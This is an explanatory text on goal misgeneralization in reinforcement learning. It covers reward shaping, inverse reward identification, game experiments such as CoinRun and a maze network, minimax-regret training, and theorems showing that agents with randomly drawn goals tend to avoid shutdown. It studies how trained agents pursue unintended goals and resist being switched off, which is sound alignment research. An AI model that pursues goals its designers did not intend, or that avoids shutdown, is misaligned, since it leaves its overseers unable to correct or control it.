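Suppose the laundry robot's potential is 1 while it holds a garment and 0 otherwise, with a discount of 0.9. It picks up a sock on its first step, carries it for two steps and drops it in the basket on the fourth. The additions to its reward are +0.9 for picking up the sock, −0.1 for each step of carrying and −1 for letting go. Discounted, they come to 0.9 − 0.09 − 0.081 − 0.729 = 0. The robot gets early feedback that picking things up is useful, but the additions don't change its total discounted reward. With a plain bonus of 0.9 for each pick-up and no penalty for letting go, it could collect reward all day by lifting and dropping the same sock.

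Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping of this kind preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Someone who read only the shaped reward function might conclude that the robot is meant to value holding socks for its own sake, and would then predict its behaviour wrongly. Goals that differ only in scale or shaping make no practical difference to a customer, so the concern is the other goals that fit the training data.

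### A coin at the end of the level

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* uses the example of CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so goals that value the coin and goals that value the end both fit the training data. A small calculation shows how many goals lie between and around these two, and how more training levels rule them out.

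We can describe a goal by two numbers, a weight c on reaching the coin and a weight e on reaching the end. Doubling both numbers doesn't change which behavior scores best, so only the direction of the arrow from (0, 0) to (c, e) matters. When the coin always lies at the end, the agent gets c + e by going there and 0 by standing still. Every goal with c + e above 0 therefore fits the training data, which is half of all directions. These goals include the designers' goal, (1, 0), as well as (0, 1), which ignores the coin, and (−1, 2), which penalizes reaching the coin but rewards reaching the end by more.

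Training could also include levels in which the coin and the end are in different places, equally far away, and reaching either one finishes the level. The designers reward only the coin, and the agent learns to take it. A goal that fits must now also have c greater than e. A quarter of all directions meet both conditions, and (0, 1) and (−1, 2) no longer fit.

Two of the surviving goals are (1, 0) and (1, 0.5). An agent with either goal plays all the training levels perfectly. Suppose each step of distance multiplies value by a discount of 0.8, and a new level has the coin five steps away and the end one step away. For the agent with goal (1, 0), the coin is worth 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and the end is worth nothing, so it goes for the coin. For the agent with goal (1, 0.5), the coin is still worth 0.33, but the end is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so it goes to the end without collecting the coin.

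The designers could add such levels to the training set. If the agent learns to fetch the coin even when it is four steps further away than the end, e must be less than 0.8⁴ times c, or about 0.41c, which rules out (1, 0.5). To limit how negative e can be, they could also offer the agent a choice of two coins, one at the end and the other elsewhere, one step further away. Taking the nearer coin is best only if c + e is at least 0.8c, so e cannot be below −0.2c. Together, the two tests leave about 9% of all directions.

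Yet (1, 0.1) is still in the set. To remove it, the designers would need a level with the coin at least eleven steps further away than the end. If the end is one step away and the coin twelve, an agent that goes to the end loses a discounted reward of only 0.07, compared with 0.8 for missing a coin one step away. The policy-gradient update is proportional to the return, so training corrects this mistake much more weakly. In general, a nearly right goal leads to wrong choices only where the designers' reward function gives the options nearly equal reward, and training corrects mistakes most weakly there.

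The percentages describe the geometry of two weights, not the odds that training will produce a particular goal. They also depend on the units. Measuring the weight of the end in units a tenth of the size would raise the share that remains after the equal-distance levels from 25% to 47%, though the goals would be the same.

Two weights also leave out most of what could vary. The calculation took the discount as given, but the agent might have learned a different one. With a discount of 0.95, an agent with goal (1, 0.5) does fetch the coin in the new level, because fetching it is worth 0.77 to the agent and skipping it is worth 0.48. And if a level after release contained a gem unlike anything in training, the agent's goal could give it any weight, positive or negative. Training on more levels with coins would narrow the range for e but would not constrain the gem's weight.

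### When behaviour reveals the reward

The question of how much an agent's choices reveal about its aims is older than machine learning. In 1964 the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover a controller's cost function from its optimal behaviour, and economists took up similar problems in the 1970s. Their practical reason, which the economist Robert Lucas made famous, was that people adapt their decisions when policy changes, so patterns in their past behaviour may not continue. To predict what people will do under new rules, one needs to know what they want.

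Cao and colleagues work out exactly what remains unknown about the reward when an observer knows the policy perfectly. If an agent always takes the best action, its choices show which action it prefers but not by how much. The paper therefore studies agents that maximise the return plus a bonus for randomness, λ times the entropy of their action probabilities. Such an agent takes every action with positive probability and takes better ones more often, as the robot with logits did. Its probabilities show how strong its preferences are, so the observer can work with equations instead of inequalities.

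Even so, one policy does not determine one reward function. For a policy π, choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues prove that exactly one reward function makes π optimal and gives each state the value v:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The observer can choose any v, and each choice gives a different reward function that explains the behaviour equally well. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state.

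If the robot in the hall and laundry room example chooses the laundry room for its next step 80% of the time, wherever it is, infinitely many goals could explain its behavior. Here are three, with λ at 1 and a discount of 0.9. The goal may reward only the choice, giving 1.39 more for choosing the laundry room than for choosing the hall. It may reward only the robot's location, giving 1.54 more for each step in the laundry room than for each step in the hall. Or it may give 3 more for being in the laundry room than for being in the hall, but subtract 1.31 each time the robot chooses to go or stay there. The table gives the probability that the robot chooses the laundry room under each explanation with the original discount, with a discount of 0.5, and on the last step of a session whose end is known in advance and brings no reward of its own.

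| What the robot values | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.5 | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the laundry room | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Being in the laundry room | 80% | 68% | 50% |
| Being there, at a cost for each choice | 80% | 55% | 21% |

The original policy depends on both immediate rewards and the value of future states, and observing it for longer under the same conditions will not separate the two. A robot that gives the future less weight makes different choices. On the last step, the choice depends only on its immediate reward, because no future states follow.

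Cao and colleagues turn this into a theorem about two agents that share a reward function but differ in their discount or live in environments with different transition probabilities. If the two situations differ enough, at most one reward function explains both policies, apart from an added constant. The precise condition concerns two functions w and w̃ on the states. It requires that

w(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σₛ′ P̃(s′ | s, a) w̃(s′)

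can hold for all states and actions only if w or w̃ is constant, where the tilde marks the second agent's discount and environment. Otherwise, a change of reward could hide in both policies at once. When actions have sufficiently varied effects, the condition usually holds, since it then involves many more equations than unknowns. In practice an observer estimates policies from limited data, and if the equations are close to redundant, small errors in the estimates become large errors in the reward.

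This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's result that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment, because the two results define reward differently. In Ng, Harada and Russell's result, the shaping bonus depends on the state the agent reaches, so it adjusts when the same action leads somewhere new. Cao and colleagues define reward by state and action alone. In one environment, the reward functions that explain a policy differ by exactly the shaping bonus averaged over next states. When the transition probabilities change, that average can change, but a bonus tied to the state and action stays the same, so it no longer cancels out.

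One environment can be enough if the observer knows that the robot's reward depends only on where it is. The middle row of the table is then the only explanation left, apart from a constant. This fails when states fall into groups that the agent must visit in turn. For example, if a robot alternates between day and night shifts and the discount is 0.9, adding 9 to the reward for every day shift and subtracting 10 for every night shift does not change its behaviour, because each gain of 9 cancels the discounted loss that follows. A fixed deadline can also be enough, as the last column suggests, provided that the reward does not change over time and the agent can reach all the states by sufficiently varied routes.

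These results assume that the agent is optimal and that an ideal observer knows its policy in every state, λ, the discount and how the environment works. A manufacturer who trains a robot in twenty flats knows its behaviour only in the states that occur there, so the training-compatible set is larger than any in the table. The manufacturer also cannot adjust the discount of a goal that the network has learned. They can test the frozen network in new flats, and each test reveals more about the goal it already has. Training it further in those flats, however, may change the goal while the manufacturer is trying to identify it.

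Training penalises a language model for diverging from the pretrained model, so even a model that does its training task perfectly will not always choose the answer with the highest reward. The reward function that trained it may then fall outside the set as Krakovna and Kramar define it, though Krakovna has said that she did not intend the definition for language models. The entropy bonus in Cao and colleagues is similar to this penalty, since it in effect penalises the agent for diverging from a policy that picks actions uniformly at random.

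### Whether the network has such a goal

The calculations so far treat goals as descriptions of behaviour. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* follows Richard Ngo in using a stronger definition, in which a goal is a set of internal representations of outcomes that the agent favours or disfavours. For simplicity, it then treats learning such a goal as learning a reward function.

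Turner objected to this step when Krakovna presented the work online. Building on *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that calling reward functions goals encourages people to expect a reward function inside the trained network. He thought networks may well have goals, but in another form. His example was a network that steers a mouse through mazes. When a certain activation in the network is strong enough, the mouse heads for the corresponding part of the maze. Turner would call this a partial encoding of a goal, although it doesn't add up discounted rewards.

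Another reader defended the definition by arguing that a policy can be optimal for a reward function even if no part of the network stores that function, just as an object's momentum is conserved even if someone has labelled it with the wrong figure. Expected utility theory similarly shows that an agent with sufficiently orderly preferences acts as if it maximised a utility function, without requiring the agent to represent one internally. Turner had pointed out that an agent's policy can be inconsistent with its critic, the network that predicts returns. The reader did not consider this an objection, since the policy only has to be consistent with some value function, which need not be the one engineers have labelled as such. Krakovna agreed that her argument did not need an explicit representation and offered to refer to implicit ones instead.

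Turner replied that such descriptions are too easy to find after the fact, and the mathematics supports him. Cao and colleagues note that any policy is optimal for a reward function that gives a positive reward to the action the policy chooses in each state and zero to all others. By this standard, a robot that repeatedly drives into the same wall has the goal of doing so. A purely behavioural notion of goals therefore predicts nothing unless one restricts the candidates, for example to goals that one can state briefly and that keep working in new situations.

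With such a restriction, the two views often agree about a case once all the behaviour is known. Suppose that in every test flat the white basket stands against the left-hand wall. One robot's network locates the nearest white container and plans a route to it. Another robot has learned to follow the left-hand wall until white fills the camera image, and then to drop the clothes. Both score perfectly, and the goal "put clothes into the white container" fits the behaviour of both. In a home with a bathtub in the middle of the room, the planner puts the clothes in the bathtub, while the wall-follower circles the room without dropping them. Anyone who has watched both will deny that the wall-follower was pursuing white containers.

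The disagreement matters earlier, when the manufacturer has only the training behaviour to go on. The manufacturer can use the training-compatible set to work out which goals the robot might have, but not whether it has one at all. Looking inside the network can help. If engineers find an activation that marks the container's location, alter it, and see the robot carry its sock to the altered location, they have evidence of something goal-like that they could not get from watching the robot in the test flats, however long they watched.

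Krakovna objected that Turner offered no precise alternative. He and his collaborators describe agents in terms of "shards", motives that past rewards have strengthened and that become active in particular contexts. She asked whether a shard is a policy, a utility function restricted to some contexts, or some other mathematical object. She suggested that an agent with shards might simply have several goals from the training-compatible set and pursue different ones in different situations. Turner admitted that he had no better formalism, but held that a correct informal account is better than an incorrect formal one. He also denied that realistic goal pursuit has to look like maximising a discounted sum.

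He cited his team's work on the maze network, where they weakly suspected that the agent's priorities changed with its position. They thought a coalition of simple motives might describe this more naturally than a single utility function, which would have to be very contrived, though they allowed that some simple function might still work. But an agent with one fixed goal can also appear to change priorities as it moves. The CoinRun agent with the goal (1, 0.5), for example, takes the coin when the coin and the end are equally far away, and runs to the end when the end is much closer. Stronger evidence for a coalition would be an agent that sets out for the coin, turns back towards the end halfway there, and then turns round again, without learning anything new on the way. With a constant discount, every step towards the coin makes the coin more attractive relative to the end, so no fixed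 pair of weights could explain that behaviour.

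## Which goal trained agents pick up in games and mazes

When several goals are compatible with an agent's training, we can only find out which one it acts on by testing it where those goals lead to different actions. Researchers have done this in small games by training an agent on levels where several goals earn full reward, then changing one detail and watching what it does.

### A coin that the agent runs past

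Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the first such experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used Procgen, a collection of video games in which a program generates each level. In their version of CoinRun, the agent runs from left to right past monsters and obstacles. It gets a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ends the level, and no reward for anything else. In training, the coin always lay next to the wall at the right-hand end. The agents saw only the screen's pixels and were trained with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

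For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. Agents trained with other random seeds did the same. The reward function contained no mistake, since it rewarded exactly what the designers wanted.

The number of coins collected is a misleading measure, because an agent that runs to the right will bump into many of them by accident. In a later paper on the game, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent ran past the coin and then jumped up and down indefinitely.

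Making the coin invisible gives a cleaner comparison, because the agent's skill stays the same. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment this way, with a different training algorithm, ten random seeds and 1,000 test episodes. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. In a similar comparison, Langosco's team found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent blind to it would, so the coin may have attracted them a little.

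Varying the coin's position during training reduced this failure. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different shares of levels containing randomly placed coins. When only 2% of levels had them, about 2,000 out of 100,000, agents ran past the coin far less often, and larger shares helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every level, but only within the rightmost 20% of the level. Their agents found coins anywhere in the level, including the 80% where they had never seen one.

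Langosco's team call the original failure goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from a loss of competence. They also proposed a formal test for telling the two apart, which compares how probable an agent's path would be if it were steering towards some goal and if it were following an arbitrary rule. They tried the test on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. Paths that led reliably to the place where the goal used to be scored a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route scored 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so for CoinRun the evidence for a learned goal comes from watching the agent play.

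### The critic and the policy disagree

The critic's predictions of the return might reveal the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues showed the CoinRun critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. It predicted much more reward near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

In the next test, the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's predictions were highest just in front of the wall, where the coin had been in training, and dropped beyond it. But the agent ran on through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic's predictions fit the goal of reaching the wall, whereas the policy's behaviour fits the goal of moving right. Some of the drop may only mean that the critic was not trained on images from beyond the wall. Even so, an engineer who relied on the critic would have expected the agent to stop.

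The policy and the critic had learned from the same episodes and shared most of the network that processes the image, but they made different mistakes.

### Corners, colours and keys

In the first of Langosco's maze games, a mouse looks for cheese that is always in the top-right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a square region at that corner, and increased the region's size step by step from 1 to 16. Agents got better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

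This surprised the researchers, because the corner no longer perfectly predicted the reward. A likely explanation is that going to the corner first reduced the mouse's reward very little. With a discount of 0.999 per step, a mouse that makes a ten-step detour still gets 99% of the direct route's reward. In CoinRun, an agent that keeps pressing against the end wall while the coin lies elsewhere gets no reward, so training corrects this behavior much more strongly.

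The second maze game removed location as a clue. In training, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random place. The test offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and the agent chose the gem in 89% of the 102 trials where it could reach the gem without passing through the line. This is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things, and the training rewards fit both goals. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeats the test in 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends, to remove incidental differences between the two objects. Even an agent that moves at random usually reaches one of the objects in such a maze, so the study reports each agent's competence as well as its preference.

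A third game, Keys and Chests, has no single feature that always goes with the reward. The agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. It had learned to treat keys almost as a goal in themselves, even though the reward function gave no reward for collecting them.

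### When the agent changes its own surroundings, or sees its reward

Shah and colleagues added cases that don't depend on moving a coin. In one, Monster Gridworld, an agent on a 14-by-14 grid earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then apples.

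One group of agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, then kept favoring shields over apples. Only the episode length had changed, and the agents had created the unfamiliar situation themselves by destroying the monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had seen grids without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200 steps.

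The short-episode agents had received reward for apples and never for shields, so their training data was enough to tell the two goals apart. But the difference seldom affected their score. They collected more shields and fewer apples than the fully trained agents, but did not ignore apples altogether.

Another failure arose without the researchers intending it. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit five coloured spheres in an order that changed with each episode. It got a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a second character, the expert, often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the order after the expert left. Shah's team then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent still followed it and scored far worse than a policy that moves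 at random.

This agent received its latest reward as an input. If it had valued that number for its own sake, the repeated penalties should have made it stop following and start exploring. It might have kept a false belief that following raises the number, but it received evidence against that belief at every wrong sphere. "Follow your partner" describes its behaviour much better than "raise the number", so the agent clearly had neither a signal match nor a ranking match. It was also trained to predict where its partner was, which may have made following easier to learn. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a loss of competence.

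### Two goals in one maze network

Langosco's team trained fifteen maze networks, one for each size of the region where the cheese was placed, from 1-by-1 to 15-by-15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of the network trained with cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 region. Turner supervised the project and cited this network in his exchange with Krakovna. The network has 3.5 million weights and controls a mouse that starts at the bottom left of a maze on a 25-by-25 grid.

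The researchers ran the network on 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. In the rest, it went to the corner or reached neither. The networks trained with region sizes of 1 and 2 never pursued cheese outside the top-right region.

To find out whether the mouse's choice was random, Mini's team tried to predict it from three distances: from the fork to the cheese along the maze's path, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the cheese to the corner. Predictions based on these distances were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The shorter each distance was, the more likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. The team concluded that the network has several goals and that which one it follows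 depends on the maze.

But a mouse with one fixed goal that values both targets would also prefer nearby cheese, like the CoinRun agent with the goal (1, 0.5). Discounting applies equally to both targets, so a longer path to the corner should favor the cheese as much as a shorter path to the cheese does. Yet the walking distance to the cheese predicted the mouse's choice with 75.4% accuracy, while the distance to the corner predicted it less accurately than always guessing "cheese". This counts against a single goal of that kind, though the test is rough because each prediction used only one of the distances.

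The researchers' own argument rests on the straight-line distance, which should not matter to a mouse that has to walk around walls. They suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it. But the effect is small. Without the straight-line distance, their predictions were still right 81.7% of the time, and they say they are less sure of its influence than of the walking distance's.

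The evidence from inside the network is more direct. About halfway through, the network represents the maze in 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of activations. Mini's team found by eye that 11 of these channels were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in these channels with values taken from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11% of 200 cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places. So the channels affect the mouse largely, but not solely, through the position of the cheese.

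Setting one of the 32,768 activations at this layer to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better still. The network must therefore also track cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

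Mini and colleagues also recorded how the activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference from the activations made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese. They made a similar recording for the corner, and adding that difference made the mouse more likely to go there. Applying both changes at once produced both effects, which is expected if the network handles the two targets partly separately. However, subtracting the cheese difference usually had the same result as hiding the cheese, so it may stop the mouse from detecting the cheese rather than weaken any desire for it. The study shows convincingly that the network represents where the cheese is and uses this to steer. It gives less evidence about how the network weighs the cheese against the corner.

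The result also complicates the idea that training selects just one of the compatible goals. Both targets led to reward in training, and this network remained disposed to seek both.

### Training against the worst level

If training levels in which two goals require different behavior are very rare, the agent may do well on average without learning to handle them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalized this and tested a remedy in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

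The proxy goal calls for similar behaviour to the intended goal in most of training. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, as in a maze with the cheese in the corner. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return under the intended goal. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets after release are distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

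Standard training maximises the average return over the training levels, but in practice it stops somewhat short of the maximum. Suppose returns are scaled from 0 to 1 and training can end at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. By the first theorem, if α is at most ε, one of these policies pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere and, after release, falls more than βC short of the best intended return.

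The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy in every level, even where this sacrifices the intended goal. The policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. For example, if the cheese lies outside the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. A training run that ends within 0.02 of the best could have produced this mouse. The theorem doesn't establish how likely that is, because the paper leaves out the biases of gradient descent.

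The remedy uses regret, which is how far a policy π falls short of the best possible return in a level θ:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is the expected return under the intended goal. Training now aims for the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary chooses the levels, rather than for a good average across levels. This objective is called minimax expected regret. If the mouse ignores cheese outside the corner, the adversary chooses levels with the cheese outside the corner, however rare they were originally.

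The second theorem is that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return after release, whatever β is. In this setting the policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could act optimally in every level and have zero regret. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so in any mixture of levels.

Choosing levels with high regret works better here than choosing levels with low return. An adversary that seeks low return could choose mazes where walls surround the cheese, so that every policy earns nothing and the mouse has nothing to learn. Regret in such a maze is zero because no policy could have done better.

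Much of the contrast between the theorems arises because coming within 0.02 of the best return in every level is far harder than doing so on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that the policies within ε of the minimax optimum are exactly those that come within ε of the best return under every possible mixture of levels. The second theorem therefore tells designers what kind of policy to aim for, but doesn't show that training can produce one. It also assumes that designers can generate the levels in which the goals conflict and that the reward is correct there. If the agent cannot see everything about its level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee becomes weaker.

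The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds. During training, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner in the first world and on a dish in the second. The third world is a version of Keys and Chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing training levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels.

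Under domain randomisation, a standard method that draws training levels at random from a fixed mixture, agents pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in the corner and keys worlds and about 1% in the dish world. Below these thresholds, the agents still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in the test levels, so they had not simply failed to learn the game.

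The regret-based methods store levels on which the agent seems to have done badly and train on them more often. One method, PLR, can only store levels it has already drawn from the original mixture. Another, ACCEL, also creates similar levels by making small edits to stored ones. In the corner world, every version the researchers tried trained agents to go to the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with even fewer. ACCEL performed best when it knew the exact best return for each level, and it then worked in all three worlds even with one distinguishing level in 100,000.

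In practice, nobody knows the best possible return in a complicated level, so the more realistic versions estimate regret as the gap between the agent's highest past return there and its current average. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse with this estimate than domain randomisation. High returns are hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests. If an agent has never played such a level well, its best past return is close to its current average, and the method estimates almost no regret. This is the same problem as the robot's untried action worth 10.

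The methods also depend on finding distinguishing levels. If the mixture contains none, PLR has none to store. ACCEL could still prevent the failure, but only when the researchers let its edits turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner.

### How much variety is enough

Varying a few per cent of levels can be enough to change what an agent pursues, but there is no general threshold. Placing coins randomly in 2% of levels largely corrected the CoinRun agent's goal, while two of the three grid worlds needed about 10%. The studies use different games and networks, so the cause of this gap is unclear. The amount of reward an agent loses by pursuing the unintended goal probably matters, as the detours in the first maze game suggest, since they lost the agent little. The agent must also sometimes find the intended reward by chance, which a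 mouse that always goes straight to the corner rarely does.

Varying one feature during training may not determine what an agent learns about another. In the second maze game, the yellow line appeared all over the maze, which ruled out any goal tied to a fixed place, but the agent could still have learned to pursue either the line's colour or its shape. A tester who moved the line around in new mazes would have found nothing wrong.

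In nearly all of these games, the researchers had a particular rival goal in mind and could build levels to expose it. The manufacturer of the laundry robot has no list of rival goals to test for, and might vary the colour of the basket for years without thinking of bathtubs. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately designed many of their examples to fail, so these examples are weak evidence of how often the failure occurs in practice. They suggest picking features that stay constant in training, varying each one in tests, and counting how many of these changes lead the agent to pursue the wrong goal.

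The games also offer few possible goals, mostly places, objects and colours on a small screen. Only the agent that followed its partner received its reward as an input, and none could find out that a training process was scoring it. We therefore cannot infer from their failures how often a system with that knowledge would learn to pursue the score itself.

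## What follows if the goal is drawn at random

Experiments in games can reveal only the rival goals that someone thought to test for. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar instead studied what most goals in the training-compatible set have in common. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent whose goal is drawn at random from the set will probably avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. Researchers in this field count avoiding shutdown as power-seeking because an agent that stays on keeps more options available.

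### Counting rearrangements

The proof rests on a theorem in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022). The paper's introductory example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him. If he turns right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose he assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in some order and picks the outcome with the highest utility. Of the six possible orders, two assign 10 to the ghost and four assign it to a fruit, so he stays alive under two thirds of them.

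The set of all rearrangements of one list of numbers is called its orbit. To count within an orbit, Turner and Tadepalli use swaps. Take any order under which Pac-Man dies. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's gives an order under which he lives, and swapping it with the apple's gives another. In general, they consider a decision rule and two sets of outcomes, A and B. They call the rule retargetable from A to B by n swaps if three conditions hold:

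1. Each of the n swaps turns any arrangement that leads to A into one that leads to B.
2. The new arrangement still belongs to the collection of arrangements under study.
3. Two different swaps never produce the same arrangement.

If D arrangements in an orbit lead to A, then at least nD lead to B. Leaving ties aside, the share that leads to B is at least

nD / (nD + D) = n / (n + 1)

The argument doesn't require the agent to maximise anything. A Pac-Man who always picks the outcome he likes least also survives under four of the six orders. A Pac-Man who runs into the ghost regardless of his utilities is not retargetable, because swapping them doesn't change what he does.

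The result also doesn't depend on power in the ordinary sense. Turner and Tadepalli apply it to the opening move in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where they consider five possible actions. An agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward will choose something other than "down" under at least four fifths of the arrangements, because there are four other actions. Survival is the more common choice in Pac-Man for the same reason, because it leads to more outcomes than death does.

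### The shutdown theorem

The count in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can cover all reward functions, but training favours some over others, so Krakovna and Kramar restrict it to the training-compatible set. They suppose the trained agent reaches a state it has never visited, s_new. One action there leads with certainty to a shutdown state, where the agent arrives once and receives the reward once. The other actions lead into unfamiliar parts of the environment. Some of the states there are recurrent, meaning the agent has a way to return to them repeatedly with certainty.

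Suppose a customer unpacks the laundry robot in a new home, where it can either switch itself off or go into the kitchen and stay there. Its learned goal gives the off state a reward of r_off and each step in the kitchen a reward of r_kit. With a discount of 0.9, switching off is worth r_off, while staying in the kitchen is worth r_kit × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or 10 r_kit. (Both options start one step from now, so the discount on that step cancels.) The proof calls this multiplier the expected discounted visit count:

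V = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · 1(sₜ = s_rec) ]

The sum starts at t = 1, the first step after the choice. The term 1(sₜ = s_rec) is 1 if the agent is in the recurrent state at step t and 0 otherwise. E is the average over chance events.

The proof assumes a high discount factor because it needs V to be greater than 1. If the robot could be in the kitchen only on every tenth step, V would be 0.59 with a discount of 0.9, but 9.55 with a discount of 0.99. Because the agent can return any number of times, V grows without limit as the discount approaches 1.

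Now suppose that the robot's goal favours switching off. Then r_off is at least V × r_kit. Since V is greater than 1 and no reward is negative, r_off must be greater than r_kit, apart from the trivial case where both are zero. Swap the two rewards. Switching off is now worth only r_kit, and staying in the kitchen is worth V × r_off, so

V × r_off > r_off > r_kit

and the robot stays on. For example, with r_off at 20 and r_kit at 1, switching off is worth 20 and the kitchen 10. After the swap, switching off is worth 1 and the kitchen 200. The large reward was enough to make shutdown best, and it is worth even more in a place where the robot can collect it repeatedly.

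Each reachable recurrent state whose V is greater than 1 provides a swap of this kind. No two swaps produce the same arrangement, because each puts the large reward in a different place. Krakovna and Kramar also argue that the swapped goal is still in the training-compatible set, since the swap changes only the rewards of states that the agent never visited. All three conditions then hold, and at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit within the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown. This minimum is one half if the kitchen is the only recurrent state and 90% if there are nine such states. A higher discount can raise n by bringing more states above the threshold.

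These shares are minimums. For instance, if the two rewards are 3 and 1, the robot stays on regardless of which one the kitchen gets, because the kitchen is worth either 10 or 30 and switching off is worth at most 3.

### What the assumptions contribute

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions and ask for research on relaxing them. They assume that the agent learns a goal during training and that this goal is drawn at random from the training-compatible set, with every member equally likely. They also assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that rewards are never negative, that the discount factor is high, and that the agent cannot get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.

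The fraction n/(n + 1) is a share of the rearrangements of the same reward values. Drawing the goal at random from those rearrangements turns the share into a probability, but the fraction does not measure how often real training runs produce each arrangement. Suppose that 99 out of 100 training runs produced a robot with a reward of 20 for being off and 1 for the kitchen, and one run produced the reverse. Half of the arrangements would still favour staying on, as the theorem requires, but 99 of the 100 robots would switch themselves off.

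The theorem's ban on negative rewards also matters. When the robot moved between a hall and a laundry room, rewards of 0 and 1 fitted its behaviour, and so did −10 and −9. Nothing in training separates these goals if the robot cannot end its sessions early. But if it later has an off switch with a reward of 0, a robot with the first goal stays on, because staying in the laundry room is worth 10. A robot with the second goal, which the theorem does not cover, switches off, because staying is worth −90.

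Allowing negative rewards would not always reverse the conclusion, because a robot with many places to go needs only one with a positive reward. Suppose each place is equally likely to have a positive or negative reward, and the robot can settle in any of them and gives future rewards a lot of weight. The chance that it has a reason to stay switched on is 1 in 2 if it has one place to go, and 511 in 512 if it has nine.

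### A door the robot left shut

Swapping the rewards of unvisited states can remove a goal from the set if the agent could have entered those states during training, as in the case of the test flats with open front doors. The six assumptions don't exclude this. The last one rules out routes from the new state back to the training states, but it allows routes from the training states to the new state.

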